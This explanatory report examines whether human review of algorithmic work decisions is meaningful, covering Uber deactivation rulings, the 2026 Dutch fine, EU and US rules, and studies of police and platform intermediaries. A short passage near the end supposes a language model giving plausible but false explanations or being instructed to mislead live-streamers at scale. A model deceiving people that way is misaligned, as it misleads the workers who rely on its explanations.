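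- what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had;
- how their work had influenced the decisions;
- any sign that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side;
- examples or numbers of cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to remove him, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

The fourth driver lost because Uber said it had interviewed him before the deactivation, and again nobody challenged the statement. The court considered this enough to make human intervention plausible. An interview is good evidence that somebody dealt with the driver's own case, although an interviewer can still just follow the software's recommendation.

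The drivers' supporters have described the ruling in stronger terms than the court used. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) statement *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* says the court found the review to be nothing more than a symbolic act. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes the finding similarly. But the court ruled on what Uber had shown. Even if the Krakow staff examined every file carefully, Uber would still have lost if it could not prove that they had. The result also did not depend on whether the drivers had cheated, because Article 22 applies either way.

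Uber had also argued that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help drivers evade the checks. The worry about evasion is reasonable, because a driver who knows that the limit is ten paid cancellations can stop at nine. But the court held that these concerns did not justify withholding all information. Uber had to name the factors it had considered and their weight at an aggregate level, which a company could do without publishing the exact limits.

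The court went further in another case decided that day, about Ola. The company used a fraud probability score to label drivers "suspicious" or "not suspicious". Zwenne notes that the court treated the score itself as an automated decision, whatever Ola decided to do afterwards. Ola's next steps depended on the score, and a bad one was a serious accusation that could lead to a report to the transport authority and the loss of a taxi licence. On this reasoning, Article 22 may apply even if a careful reviewer checks the case at the end of the process.

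According to ADCU, Uber responded to the ruling by supplying more information about its human reviewers while still arguing that the decisions had not been automated. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had explained nothing about the automated part of the decisions to two of the drivers. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, or 146 days of penalties at €4,000 a day, and the daily penalty continued to accrue. The judge suggested that Uber might be withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model.

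### The 2026 fine

The largest case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because of Uber's headquarters in Amsterdam. On 21 August 2026, it announced a fine of €824,990,000 for automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022 and for failing to inform drivers about them properly.

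CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that Uber blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low ratings, with no human taking part in any of these decisions. The suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first.

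Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and chances to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently remove those drivers without human review. It also denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, so the two sides disagree about how drivers were removed for low ratings. Reviewers' case notes from the time would be good evidence for Uber, but a general policy requiring review would be much weaker, as the 2023 judgment showed.

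Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes temporary blocks for suspected fraud, which may have affected many more people. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, notes that the authority has not published its own figure.

The small number of drivers supports Uber's argument for a smaller fine, but it also makes a missing review harder to excuse, because one person could have read every case. At an hour for each of the 126 drivers, the work would have taken 126 hours, or just over three weeks of one person's working time in a year.

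The fine is large because regulators calculate it from the whole company's turnover. PPC Land puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4%. Courts often reduce or annul such fines on appeal. The authority says Uber has since stopped the practices.

The law may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to let companies make decisions by automated means alone in the permitted cases, even if a human could have made the same decision. PPC Land thinks the regulator's analysis would have been different under that text. The EU's Platform Work Directive adds further rules for platforms.

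### No reviewer, or a reviewer who changes nothing

The court and the regulator dealt with different stages of the process, so Uber's statement that people reviewed permanent removals for fraud does not answer most of the regulator's findings:

| Uber's decision | Who reviewed it | What the court or regulator found |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary block for suspected fraud | Nobody, according to the regulator | Unlawfully automated (2026) |
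| Permanent removal for fraud | Two risk-team employees, according to Uber | Review not shown to be real for three drivers, but plausible for a fourth (2023) |
| Temporary block for low ratings | Nobody, according to the regulator | Unlawfully automated (2026) |
| Permanent removal for low ratings | Nobody, according to the regulator; Uber denies this | Unlawfully automated (2026) |

An investigator can trace an account from the signal to the block and see fairly easily whether a person handled it. Showing that a reviewer had no influence is harder, because the investigator needs to know what that person read, how long it took and whether a different result was possible. A company could respond to the fine by having someone click "approve" before each block, which would add a nominal review and leave drivers no better off.

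Uber has an argument for blocking some accounts before anyone reviews them, because a cheating driver costs somebody money every hour the account stays open. But an honest driver loses all income from the app during the block, even if a reviewer clears him later. Suppose a cheating driver costs Uber and its passengers €60 a day, while a block costs an honest driver €150 a day. Blocking immediately then prevents more loss than it causes only if more than about 71% of the flagged drivers are cheating (150 divided by 210).

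Often the company could withhold the disputed cancellation fees and let the driver keep working until a reviewer has read the file. This would protect most of the money and do little harm to an honest driver. If the signal suggested that passengers were in danger, this would not be enough, and a quick block followed by a quick review would be easier to defend.

Human review is much harder to provide for decisions that software makes constantly. A new Dutch lawsuit against Uber, summarised in Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, concerns how software sets drivers' pay and assigns trips. The foundation bringing the suit argues that these decisions also break Article 22. No risk team could review every trip offer before the passenger gave up waiting, so if the claim succeeds, Uber would probably have to change the system rather than add reviewers.

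### Why two signatures prove little

Uber required two employees to agree, but how strongly this rule protects drivers depends on whether the second employee checks the case independently.

Suppose the software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and is wrong about 50 of them. Each reviewer recognises an innocent driver 80% of the time and never clears a guilty one. If the two work independently, both will miss an innocent driver only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so two of the 50 will lose their accounts. If the second reviewer always copies the first, ten will. If neither reads the file, all 50 will:

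| How the two reviewers work | Innocent drivers removed | Share of all flags reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2 | 4.8% |
| The second copies the first | 10 | 4.0% |
| Neither reads the file | 50 | 0% |

In all three cases, every removed driver's file would contain two approvals. The share of flags that reviewers reverse would reveal a team that reads nothing, but it would be nearly the same for the good team and the team whose second member copies, although the copying team removes five times as many innocent drivers. A low share also doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If the software were wrong about five of every 1,000 drivers it flagged, perfect reviewers would reverse just 0.5% of its flags.

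A company could learn more by mixing in old cases in which it already knows the driver was innocent, without telling the reviewers. It could also hide the first reviewer's conclusion from the second. The two reviews still wouldn't be fully independent if both relied on the same misleading trip record, which is another reason to ask the driver.

Caseload also affects how thoroughly a reviewer can check each case. A reviewer with 100 cases in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, which may be enough to read the signal and a few trip records but not to call a driver and check his story. A reviewer with 16 cases would have half an hour for each. The summaries of the appeal by BDK Advokati and WageIndicator don't give the Krakow team's caseload, time per case or reversal rate, and neither does Uber's reply to the fine, as Reuters reported it.

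The number of successful appeals would be a poor measure of how well the first reviewers decide. Drivers who have read that a decision is final may not bother to appeal, and those who don't know what they are accused of can only say that they did nothing wrong. A platform could reverse very few decisions on appeal because its first reviewers are excellent or because its messages don't tell drivers what to contest.

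## Legal tests of whether a human review counts

The Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had any real influence, but it did not list what a company has to give a reviewer. Other rules do list this, though several do not apply yet. Most require the reviewer to have the authority to change the result. They differ more on how long a review should take, whether the reviewer is protected from punishment and whether the worker is owed reasons.

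### What the Dutch regulator looks for

The most detailed criteria are in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation text that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published in March 2025. It explains when human review means a decision no longer falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions.

Reviewers must be able to consider everything relevant, including facts missing from the software's data. In one of the authority's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in later than colleagues, and the reviewer sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. Sometimes the reviewer has to ask the worker for such facts. If reviewers cannot look beyond the software's data, the decision may still count as solely automated.

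Reviewers must also be competent to make the decision and must understand roughly how the software reaches its results. The authority accepts that one person may not have both kinds of knowledge and suggests that a team could share the work.

Formal authority is not enough if the reviewer cannot use it. In another example, a manager gets an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct the system.

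Fear can have the same effect. The authority cites research on Polish employment offices, where staff used an algorithm to profile unemployed people. According to their handbook, the system recorded every change. A trainer also warned them that the ministry would check corrections and they would have to explain themselves. They rarely went against the algorithm. The authority concludes that employers should not punish reviewers for mistakes, though they may still check the quality of reviews. Doing both is difficult in practice, because the log used to check reviews can also intimidate careful reviewers.

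The authority sets no minimum time for a review and writes that there is "no ideal time unit". Less time makes a review less meaningful, and a decision with serious consequences needs more time. Reviewers should be able to justify accepting the software's result as well as rejecting it.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority released the final version of its whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in automated*, it covers manageable workloads, genuine authority to override and monitoring override rates. The whitepaper is guidance and creates no new duties, but the GDPR articles it is based on are in force.

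The Dutch data protection authority has already applied this test to the country's tax office. The tax office reported that people took part in decisions involving more than three-quarters of its 100 or so tools for selecting tax returns to check. The authority replied in an August letter, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), that the tax office still had to find out whether this involvement was meaningful. Time pressure or a confusing system could make a decision count as "solely automated" even if a person took part.

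A well-equipped reviewer can still fail the test by relying mainly on a score. Eerste Kamer (2025), a document from the Dutch Senate, explains that the SCHUFA ruling applies even when a person takes the final step. British data protection law now includes a similar idea in its new Article 22A, quoted in ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

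### A human decision for platform workers

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to protect people who work through apps. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exception for workers who consented to automation or whose contract supposedly requires it.

Article 10 also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. None of the other rules compared here protects reviewers so explicitly.

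Under Article 11, a platform must give a worker written reasons for suspending their account no later than the day the suspension takes effect. The worker can discuss the facts with a contact person and request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks.

These rights cover decisions that software took or only supported, so a platform cannot avoid explaining a decision by adding a human reviewer, as it partly can under the Dutch courts' reading of the GDPR. But Article 10 does not specify how much thought a person must give a suspension, so a court may have to decide whether clicking to approve it is enough.

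The directive does not yet help most workers much. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline.

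Germany's upper house asked the government for a bill in September (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). The Czech government expects the main provisions of its draft act to apply from 1 January 2027 (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026).

A courier generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Germany passes a law to implement the directive, a courier in Berlin who loses an account has to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing German law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for delay, but the fines do not go to the workers. Simet and Bacciarelli note that it fined Germany €34 million for being late to implement a directive on whistle-blowers.

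### The AI Act, California and Seattle

The EU's AI Act treats many AI systems used to recruit, evaluate, promote or dismiss workers as high-risk. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that a person can understand the systems' limits, notice automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

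These duties apply to the system as a whole, so an employer could comply without having someone review every decision. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment.

California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 on businesses' automated decisions about hiring, pay, work assignments and dismissal. They apply to these decisions from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

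This gives Californian employers much the same incentive as Article 22 gives European ones. If the reviewer meets the test, the company does not have to follow the rules on notice, opting out and access to an explanation. Separate Californian civil rights rules have applied since October 2025. They require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, though they do not require a reviewer. The data could help a worker show later what a reviewer had seen.

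Seattle's ordinance on deactivation took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers delivery and other app-based workers but not ride-hailing drivers, who come under state law. A company must investigate fairly before deactivating someone and provide the records it relied on. If the worker challenges the decision, the company must reply with a written statement certified by someone with the authority to reinstate the worker. Uber and Instacart argued that parts of the ordinance violated their freedom of speech, but a federal district court refused to block it.

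| | Dutch guidance | Platform Work Directive | AI Act | California privacy rules | Seattle ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to workers | Since July 2025, as guidance | Only through national laws | From 2 December 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 1 January 2025 |
| Authority to change the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the facts | All relevant data | Not spelled out | Must be able to interpret the output | Output and other relevant information | Fair investigation |
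| Competence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Must understand the output | Not spelled out |
| Time | Enough for the decision | Enough staff | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |
| Protection for the reviewer | Recommended | Required | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |
| Reasons | Reviewer should be able to justify the result | In writing, for suspensions | On request | On request, if the decision is automated | In writing, after a challenge |

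### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 has an exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. Regulators now interpret "necessary" strictly, so a company will struggle to rely on the exception if an employee could reasonably have made the decision. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would widen the exception to cover such decisions.

People could still ask for human intervention, so reviewers would often work after the decision instead of before it, and only people who complained would get a review. But a company that could lawfully automate decisions would have less reason to pay someone to approve them as a formality.

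The change would matter most to job applicants and ordinary employees. Platform workers in countries that have adopted the directive would keep their right to have a human decide on a suspension. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the proposal, which was still pending when the Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026. The proposal is separate from the amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties.

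### A reviewer with 120 cases a day

Suppose a reviewer at a delivery platform handles 120 flagged couriers in an eight-hour shift, an average of four minutes each, and reverses 1% of the flags. She can reinstate anyone. She sees each courier's delivery records and the software's reason for the flag. She cannot contact couriers, and she records each decision by choosing a code.

The reviewer would do poorly under the Dutch guidance, mainly because she cannot ask a courier for an explanation when the records are inconclusive. The four minutes might also be a problem. In Seattle, her inability to question the courier would make it hard to call the investigation fair, and a code would not count as a written statement. The code would not satisfy the Platform Work Directive either, although a human does take the decision.

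California's test would be easier to pass. If the supervisor analyses the delivery records instead of just confirming the flag, she probably counts as involved, and the state's rules on automated decisions would not apply. Under the AI Act, her employer would have to show that she was trained and had enough support, but the Act sets no limit on her caseload.

The four-minute average does not prove much. If 100 of her 120 cases are simple, such as an expired driving licence, and take two minutes each, she has 14 minutes for each of the other 20, which might be enough. Some reviewers get far less time. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, quoted by openparliament.ca, described "quasi-automation", in which someone looks at a decision for three to five seconds. At five seconds each, her 120 cases would take ten minutes.

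The 1% reversal rate isn't conclusive either, because it depends on how often the software is wrong. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, described by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. If the flags this reviewer checked were wrong that often, reversing only 1% would leave almost all the errors uncorrected. But the survey relied on workers' own accounts, and another platform's flags may be much more accurate.

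An employer can test a supervisor's reviews by planting cases with known errors, which the Dutch authority compares to mystery shopping. Suppose she handles 2,400 real cases over 20 shifts and reverses 24. If she catches 80% of the planted errors, about 30 real flags were probably wrong and she missed six of them. If she catches only 10%, about 240 were probably wrong and she missed 216. These estimates assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones and that she never reinstates someone who broke the rules.

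Other records would help to settle whether her review is real:

- which files she opened before each decision, and for how long;
- her notes on the case, if the platform lets her write any;
- her daily targets and the instructions she received about reversals;
- what happened after each reversal, including whether a manager reinstated the block or held it against her.

If the log shows that she opened no delivery records, her review was nominal even if she spent four minutes on each case. If she opened all of them, she may have approved every flag without thinking, so the planted cases would still be needed.

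Under the British regulator's audit guidance, ICO's *Human review*, organisations should keep a log of overrides. That log would include her 24 reversals but not any flag she approved despite disagreeing with the software, perhaps out of fear of her manager. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of responses to the Dutch consultation, includes a suggestion to let reviewers record that they disagree with the algorithm, so that these cases are recorded too.

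### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that better rules for reviewers would solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The experiment in which participants copied a biased hiring recommendation supports that claim.

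Green also argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. An agency can reassure people who might have opposed a flawed algorithm by pointing to the reviewer as a safeguard. When the algorithm then harms someone, the agency can blame the reviewer for not stopping it. Green and the researcher Ben Wagner raised this danger at a 2024 event that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites, adding that review can become a "band-aid" on a process that was broken from the start.

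Several respondents to the Dutch consultation pointed out that errors often result from earlier choices about the system, which a reviewer did not make and cannot change. If the platform's fraud rule wrongly treats every courier who shares an address as a suspect, the reviewer can reinstate couriers one at a time, but the rule will keep flagging others.

The law can leave responsibility with the company. The Dutch authority insists that an organisation should not shift it to the reviewer, and some respondents wanted large organisations to name a senior person who answers for the whole process. These measures address legal blame better than everyday blame at work, because a manager can still ask the reviewer why she let a case through.

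The Platform Work Directive goes further towards answering Green. Besides having people decide on suspensions, platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, they must change the system or stop using it. An evaluation could catch the rule about shared addresses, but a courier might have to wait up to two years for it.

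Green would keep human review, but he proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. On a smaller scale, the Dutch authority similarly recommends testing an algorithm together with its reviewers before using it. If the reviewers missed most of the errors planted in such a test, the company would know before any courier lost an account that it needed better software or a different kind of review.

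Green wrote about government agencies, which can be required to seek public approval for a new system. Private employers rarely face a comparable requirement. A courier whose account is already blocked still benefits from a competent reviewer who can read the file and restore the account, even if the reviewer could never repair the software.

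## People who translate the system for managers and workers

The Dutch data protection authority accepts that one person may not understand both the software and the work it affects, and suggests that a team could share a review. Managers who use such software every day have the same difficulty, because they get a score or a coloured map and usually cannot see how the software arrived at it. The people who built the software may know little about the managers' work, so somebody has to translate between the two groups.

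Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) named this work "algorithmic brokerage" in their review of research on algorithms in the workplace. Algorithmic brokers explain "the logic and value" of a system to different groups in an organisation. They have to promote its value because an employer gains little from predictions that staff ignore. This can mean persuading workers to accept software that puts them under closer control. Kellogg and her colleagues left open how brokers can explain a system that even a trained computer scientist may not fully understand. The best evidence on this question comes from a long study of the Dutch police.

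### A map of next week's burglaries

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes 31 months of fieldwork with the police in a large Dutch city, from October 2016 to April 2019. Waardenburg's doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), gives a fuller account. She observed the work for 565 hours, attended 47 management meetings and conducted 33 formal interviews. She also did some of the work herself and showed new staff how to use the software.

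The police's own data scientists had built the software, called the Crime Anticipation System (CAS). It divided the country into small squares and estimated the risk of crimes such as burglary in each one. The model used 47 variables, 28 about past crime and 19 about the population, such as the average house price. The developers left out data about individuals to prevent profiling. Squares above a certain risk appeared in colour on a map, with darker colours for higher risk.

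The police managers who decided where to send patrols did not want to use the map themselves. "You lost me at http," one of them told an intelligence officer. The data scientists worked in another building and rarely spoke to the managers.

After a trial in 2015, evaluators from the police academy proposed that intelligence officers should translate the predictions. These officers searched databases for colleagues, a low-status back-office job that required no knowledge of technology or police work. The evaluators wanted them to update the predictions, add details and explain why the model predicted a crime. The data scientists thought the officers could do this without understanding the model, and one said "they just get the maps".

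### From passing on predictions to replacing them

At first, the intelligence officers gave the managers every prediction. CAS covered four types of crime and 42 periods in the week, so an officer had to make 168 menu selections and type the predictions into a document. The weekly list contained an average of 28 periods and up to 56 locations. The officers were afraid to leave out a prediction that might come true, and assumed that the managers would know the basis for each one. The managers did not, and found the lists too long and vague to use.

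Waardenburg calls this the messenger role. The intelligence officers became interpreters when they tried to learn more about both the police and the model. They learned a good deal about the police by printing predictions and asking patrol officers to help make sense of them. Managers wanted fewer locations, concrete advice and possible suspects, so the intelligence officers cut the list to five periods and two locations, and added details such as outdated locks or the names of people who had committed crimes in the area before.

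The officers made much less progress with the data scientists. When they asked for a tool that would show the reasons for each prediction, they got a list of the variables. So they looked for reasons in the crime reports, wondering, for example, why CAS predicted so many burglaries in the morning. Someone who leaves home at eight and finds a broken window at six in the evening can only report that the burglary happened in between. The officers concluded that CAS counted it at eight. They suggested another method, but the data scientists said theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". When an officer pointed out that CAS was predicting car break-ins where cars were not allowed, a data scientist insisted that the place was a car park.

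Eventually, the officers became what Waardenburg calls curators, who choose what others see. Their head of department encouraged them to rely on their own expertise. The officers had the local IT desk build an Excel tool that sorted and analysed past crime reports but made no predictions. They based their advice on this analysis and sometimes checked it against CAS's predictions. The advice shrank to a single slide without sources, recommending, for instance, alcohol and drug tests for drivers on weekend nights.

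### Why the managers did not notice

The managers gave the intelligence officers about 20 minutes at the start of regular meetings and usually followed their advice. They did not know that the advice no longer came from CAS. The head of the intelligence department had told his staff not to reveal their choice of tools to the managers, who needed only a clear recommendation.

Nobody had much reason to question how the officers interpreted the predictions. The managers wanted short instructions and checked their phones when the officers showed them figures. The data scientists believed the officers were making the predictions meaningful to the police, and the officers had gained a say in where patrols went. Because the managers had never learned to read the predictions, they could not tell whether an interpretation was good or bad, or whether the officers had interpreted the predictions at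 all.

The managers also had some reason to be satisfied, because burglaries in the area fell by 47% in a year and the station won a national award. They largely credited the algorithm, but burglars might have switched to cybercrime, and the intelligence officers were already deleting most of the predictions. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm worked, and equally weak evidence that the officers' own advice was better than the model's.

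Some of their changes look doubtful. They deleted burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before. A model is most useful when it finds risks that people cannot see in recent reports, so they may have deleted the most useful predictions.

### How opaque the model really was

Waardenburg and colleagues argue that the officers replaced the predictions because they could not understand how the model produced them. This is probably only part of the reason. The thesis describes the model as a logistic regression, a fairly simple method that multiplies each variable by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. So for any square on the map, a programmer could list the variables that raised the total most compared with an average square.

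Suppose recent burglaries add 1.6 to the total, house prices add 0.2 and everything else adds 0.1. The intelligence officers could then see that the prediction depends mainly on recent burglaries. One of them, Wendy, had said that even the "top three" reasons would help. Another, Fred, said he needed the reasons to decide what to recommend. If a prediction was due to past crime, he could suggest patrols, but if it was due to wealth in the area, the police should warn residents to improve their locks.

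Such a list would have answered much of what the officers asked, though it would not have been a complete explanation. When two variables rise and fall together, the model may divide the weight between them fairly arbitrarily, and a large weight on house prices does not prove that expensive houses attract burglars. The data scientists told the officers that the mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning, but for this model a lack of cooperation seems to have been at least as big an obstacle. A large neural network would be much harder to explain.

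### Platform managers who interpret couriers' tricks

Managers can also pass what they learn from workers to a system's designers, whether or not the workers want them to. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, asked whether workers who resist a platform's software end up strengthening it. They conducted 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers, who had worked for a total of ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers worked in areas such as machine learning, product management and operations, so they mostly knew couriers through data.

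A manager might notice that couriers in one city have started rejecting far more orders. The cause could be a software fault, a trick to raise fees or a protest. Managers look for other clues, such as whether the restaurant remembers a courier collecting the food, and then decide how to classify what they have found. The classification influences how the platform responds:

| Managers' classification | What couriers did | How platforms responded |
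|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Rejected orders until the fee rose | Capped the fee, at £45 on one platform |
| Gaming | Faked their location | Updated the app |
| Gaming | Used duplicate accounts | Checked couriers' faces at intervals |
| Fraud | Marked orders as delivered but did not deliver them | Required a two-digit code at handover |
| Strike | Logged off together | Offered customers fewer restaurants, and sometimes negotiated |

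Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers often strengthen the system, because they find gaps that the platforms then close, which in effect makes them unpaid software testers. But managers first have to notice a trick, work out what is happening and decide that it is worth stopping. One manager said that nobody cared about fraud in 2015 and 2016 because the business was growing. Teams that fight fraud still clash with country heads who want growth.

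The conclusion fits some of these changes better than others. The fee cap can reduce the pay of couriers who never tried to manipulate it. The two-digit code takes couriers a little time but protects customers. One manager said it cut the share of orders that customers did not receive from 2% to 0.2%. A platform might have introduced such a code anyway. The interviews also cannot cover tricks that managers never noticed, which may still be working.

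Strikes were harder to deal with by changing the software. Managers thought strikes cost little but could damage the company's reputation, and some platforms talked to couriers' representatives. A courier who rejects 100 orders may also be saying that the pay is too low. If a manager classifies the rejections as gaming, the engineers will try to stop them and may never hear the complaint about pay.

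### Bargaining over what to measure

The workers in Krzywdzinski's study of a German logistics firm had representatives who could bargain over the system before the firm introduced it. The firm, which had more than 10,000 employees, wanted to measure manual work with wearable sensors. The software recognised movements such as walking, bending and lifting, and calculated waiting times and bottlenecks. It could also have monitored individual workers in real time.

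After a pilot at four sites, management and the works councils agreed that the firm could use the data to improve processes but not to check on individuals. The data had to be anonymous, workers could refuse to take part, and nobody would measure them during breaks. These negotiations helped persuade central management to look for problems such as badly placed shelves rather than for slow workers.

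No group could have run the project alone. Process engineers from head office visited the sites, discussed goals with local managers and asked workers about awkward workstations and faulty machines. This helped them decide where to put the sensors. After about two weeks of measurement, data scientists turned the results into charts, roughly 500 in a typical project. The engineers searched the charts for problems and implausible figures, then worked with the local managers to devise improvements, such as a new layout or another packaging machine.

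Local managers acted as brokers between the engineers and the workers. They told the engineers whether the results made sense for their site and helped convince workers to wear the sensors. Some workers called themselves "lab rats". Those who suspected surveillance left their sensors off or deliberately worked slowly, which spoiled the data. Most workers eventually accepted the project because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders, though few understood why the firm needed the measurements. The Dutch police managers also trusted people whose work they did not understand, but the German workers had a written agreement limiting what the firm could do.

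The workers lost most of their influence once the firm had its data. The firm held no workshops where they could help interpret the results, and head office planned to use the best sites' figures as targets for the others. The case covers a single firm in a country where works councils have unusually strong rights, but it suggests that workers need a say in both how a firm collects measurements and how it uses them.

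### How a broker can abuse the position

Brokers have power because they decide what other people learn about a system. Cheon and Erickson found that Amazon workers thought managers could strengthen or weaken the algorithm's effect on them. A remote reviewer at Uber could affect a driver's chances of contesting a decision by choosing what to tell him.

The developers of CAS had kept data about individuals out of the system to prevent profiling, but Dutch intelligence officers added possible suspects because managers asked for them. The officers had no obvious bad intent, yet their additions could give a suspicion about one person the authority of a neutral forecast.

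Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Algorithmic Authority*, describe something closer to deliberate deception. They spent nine months studying Chinese agencies that manage live-streamers, who earn most of their income from viewers' gifts. The study draws on 44 interviews with agency staff and current and former streamers. Agency managers told streamers that the platforms' algorithms were transparent, fair and responsive to effort, but among themselves they treated the algorithms as volatile and planned for uncertainty. Streamers who believed the managers tended to blame themselves when they did badly and to invest more in equipment and practice. Others grew doubtful, and some left the agency or the industry.

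If the intelligence officers had given managers a simple record of the CAS prediction next to the officers' own advice, with a reason for any difference, the managers would have known that they were following the officers' judgement. They might still have preferred it. Streamers would also benefit from seeing the explanations that agency staff give each other.

### Explanations written by language models

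The Dutch fieldwork ended before language models could do much of this work. Within minutes, a model could now read the map, search the crime reports and write a briefing of the length a manager prefers. It could also explain a chart to a warehouse worker in plain language and answer her questions. So employers will probably need fewer people whose main job is to pass on or rephrase a system's output.

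But a clear explanation can still be wrong. A language model that has only the map and the crime reports has no more information about how CAS works than the intelligence officers did, and may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the prediction. To check its explanation, it would need access to CAS's weights or permission to run CAS on altered data. For example, if the explanation for a dark square is recent burglaries, the language model could remove those burglaries from the data and run CAS again. If the square stayed just as dark, the explanation would probably be wrong. Software could repeat this check for every prediction, which intelligence officers would not have time to do.

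Language models are less likely to replace brokers who negotiate. A model could help a works council understand a measurement system and draft demands, but the council's power to refuse comes from the law. A better explanation would not have given the German workers a role in interpreting the results.

Whoever writes the language model's instructions could also use it to mislead people, as human intermediaries can now. For example, a live-streaming agency could have the model tell thousands of streamers at once that the algorithm rewards effort, with an answer tailored to each streamer.

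## Managers who blame the algorithm for unpopular decisions

On 18 December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California began vaccinating its staff against Covid-19. Its list for the first 5,000 doses included only seven of its more than 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors in training who treat patients on the wards. The list also included some senior doctors who had worked from home since March. Stanford had just asked residents to volunteer for extra work in intensive care. Residents protested at the hospital that morning, and Tim Morrison, a director of outpatient care, told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work", as quoted in BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020).

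The algorithm was a scoring formula. In *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, Ross and Brodwin (2020) stress that it only followed rules people had written and did not learn from data.

### Why residents scored so low

Stanford's vaccine formula gave each employee between 0 and 3.48 points, and those with the most points were first in line. According to GovTech's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, the points depended on age, job and state health guidelines. The job points reflected how common Covid-19 was in the employee's role and department, and how many of the hospital's tests came from people in that role.

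Employees over 65 or under 25 received extra points. MIT Technology Review, which obtained a slide of the formula, reported that the score also rose steadily with age. Most residents are in their late twenties or early thirties, so they gained little from either rule. They also move between departments, and Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) cites an email saying that residents received zero points because they had no fixed "location".

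A simpler formula with invented weights shows how these rules combine. Suppose each employee gets points equal to their age divided by 100, plus 0.5 if they are over 65 and up to 1 for the risk in their department. A 68-year-old professor from a medium-risk department scores 0.68 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.58, even if he works from home. A 30-year-old resident in intensive care with no recorded location scores 0.30. With her location recorded and the full point for risk, she scores 1.30, which is still below the professor.

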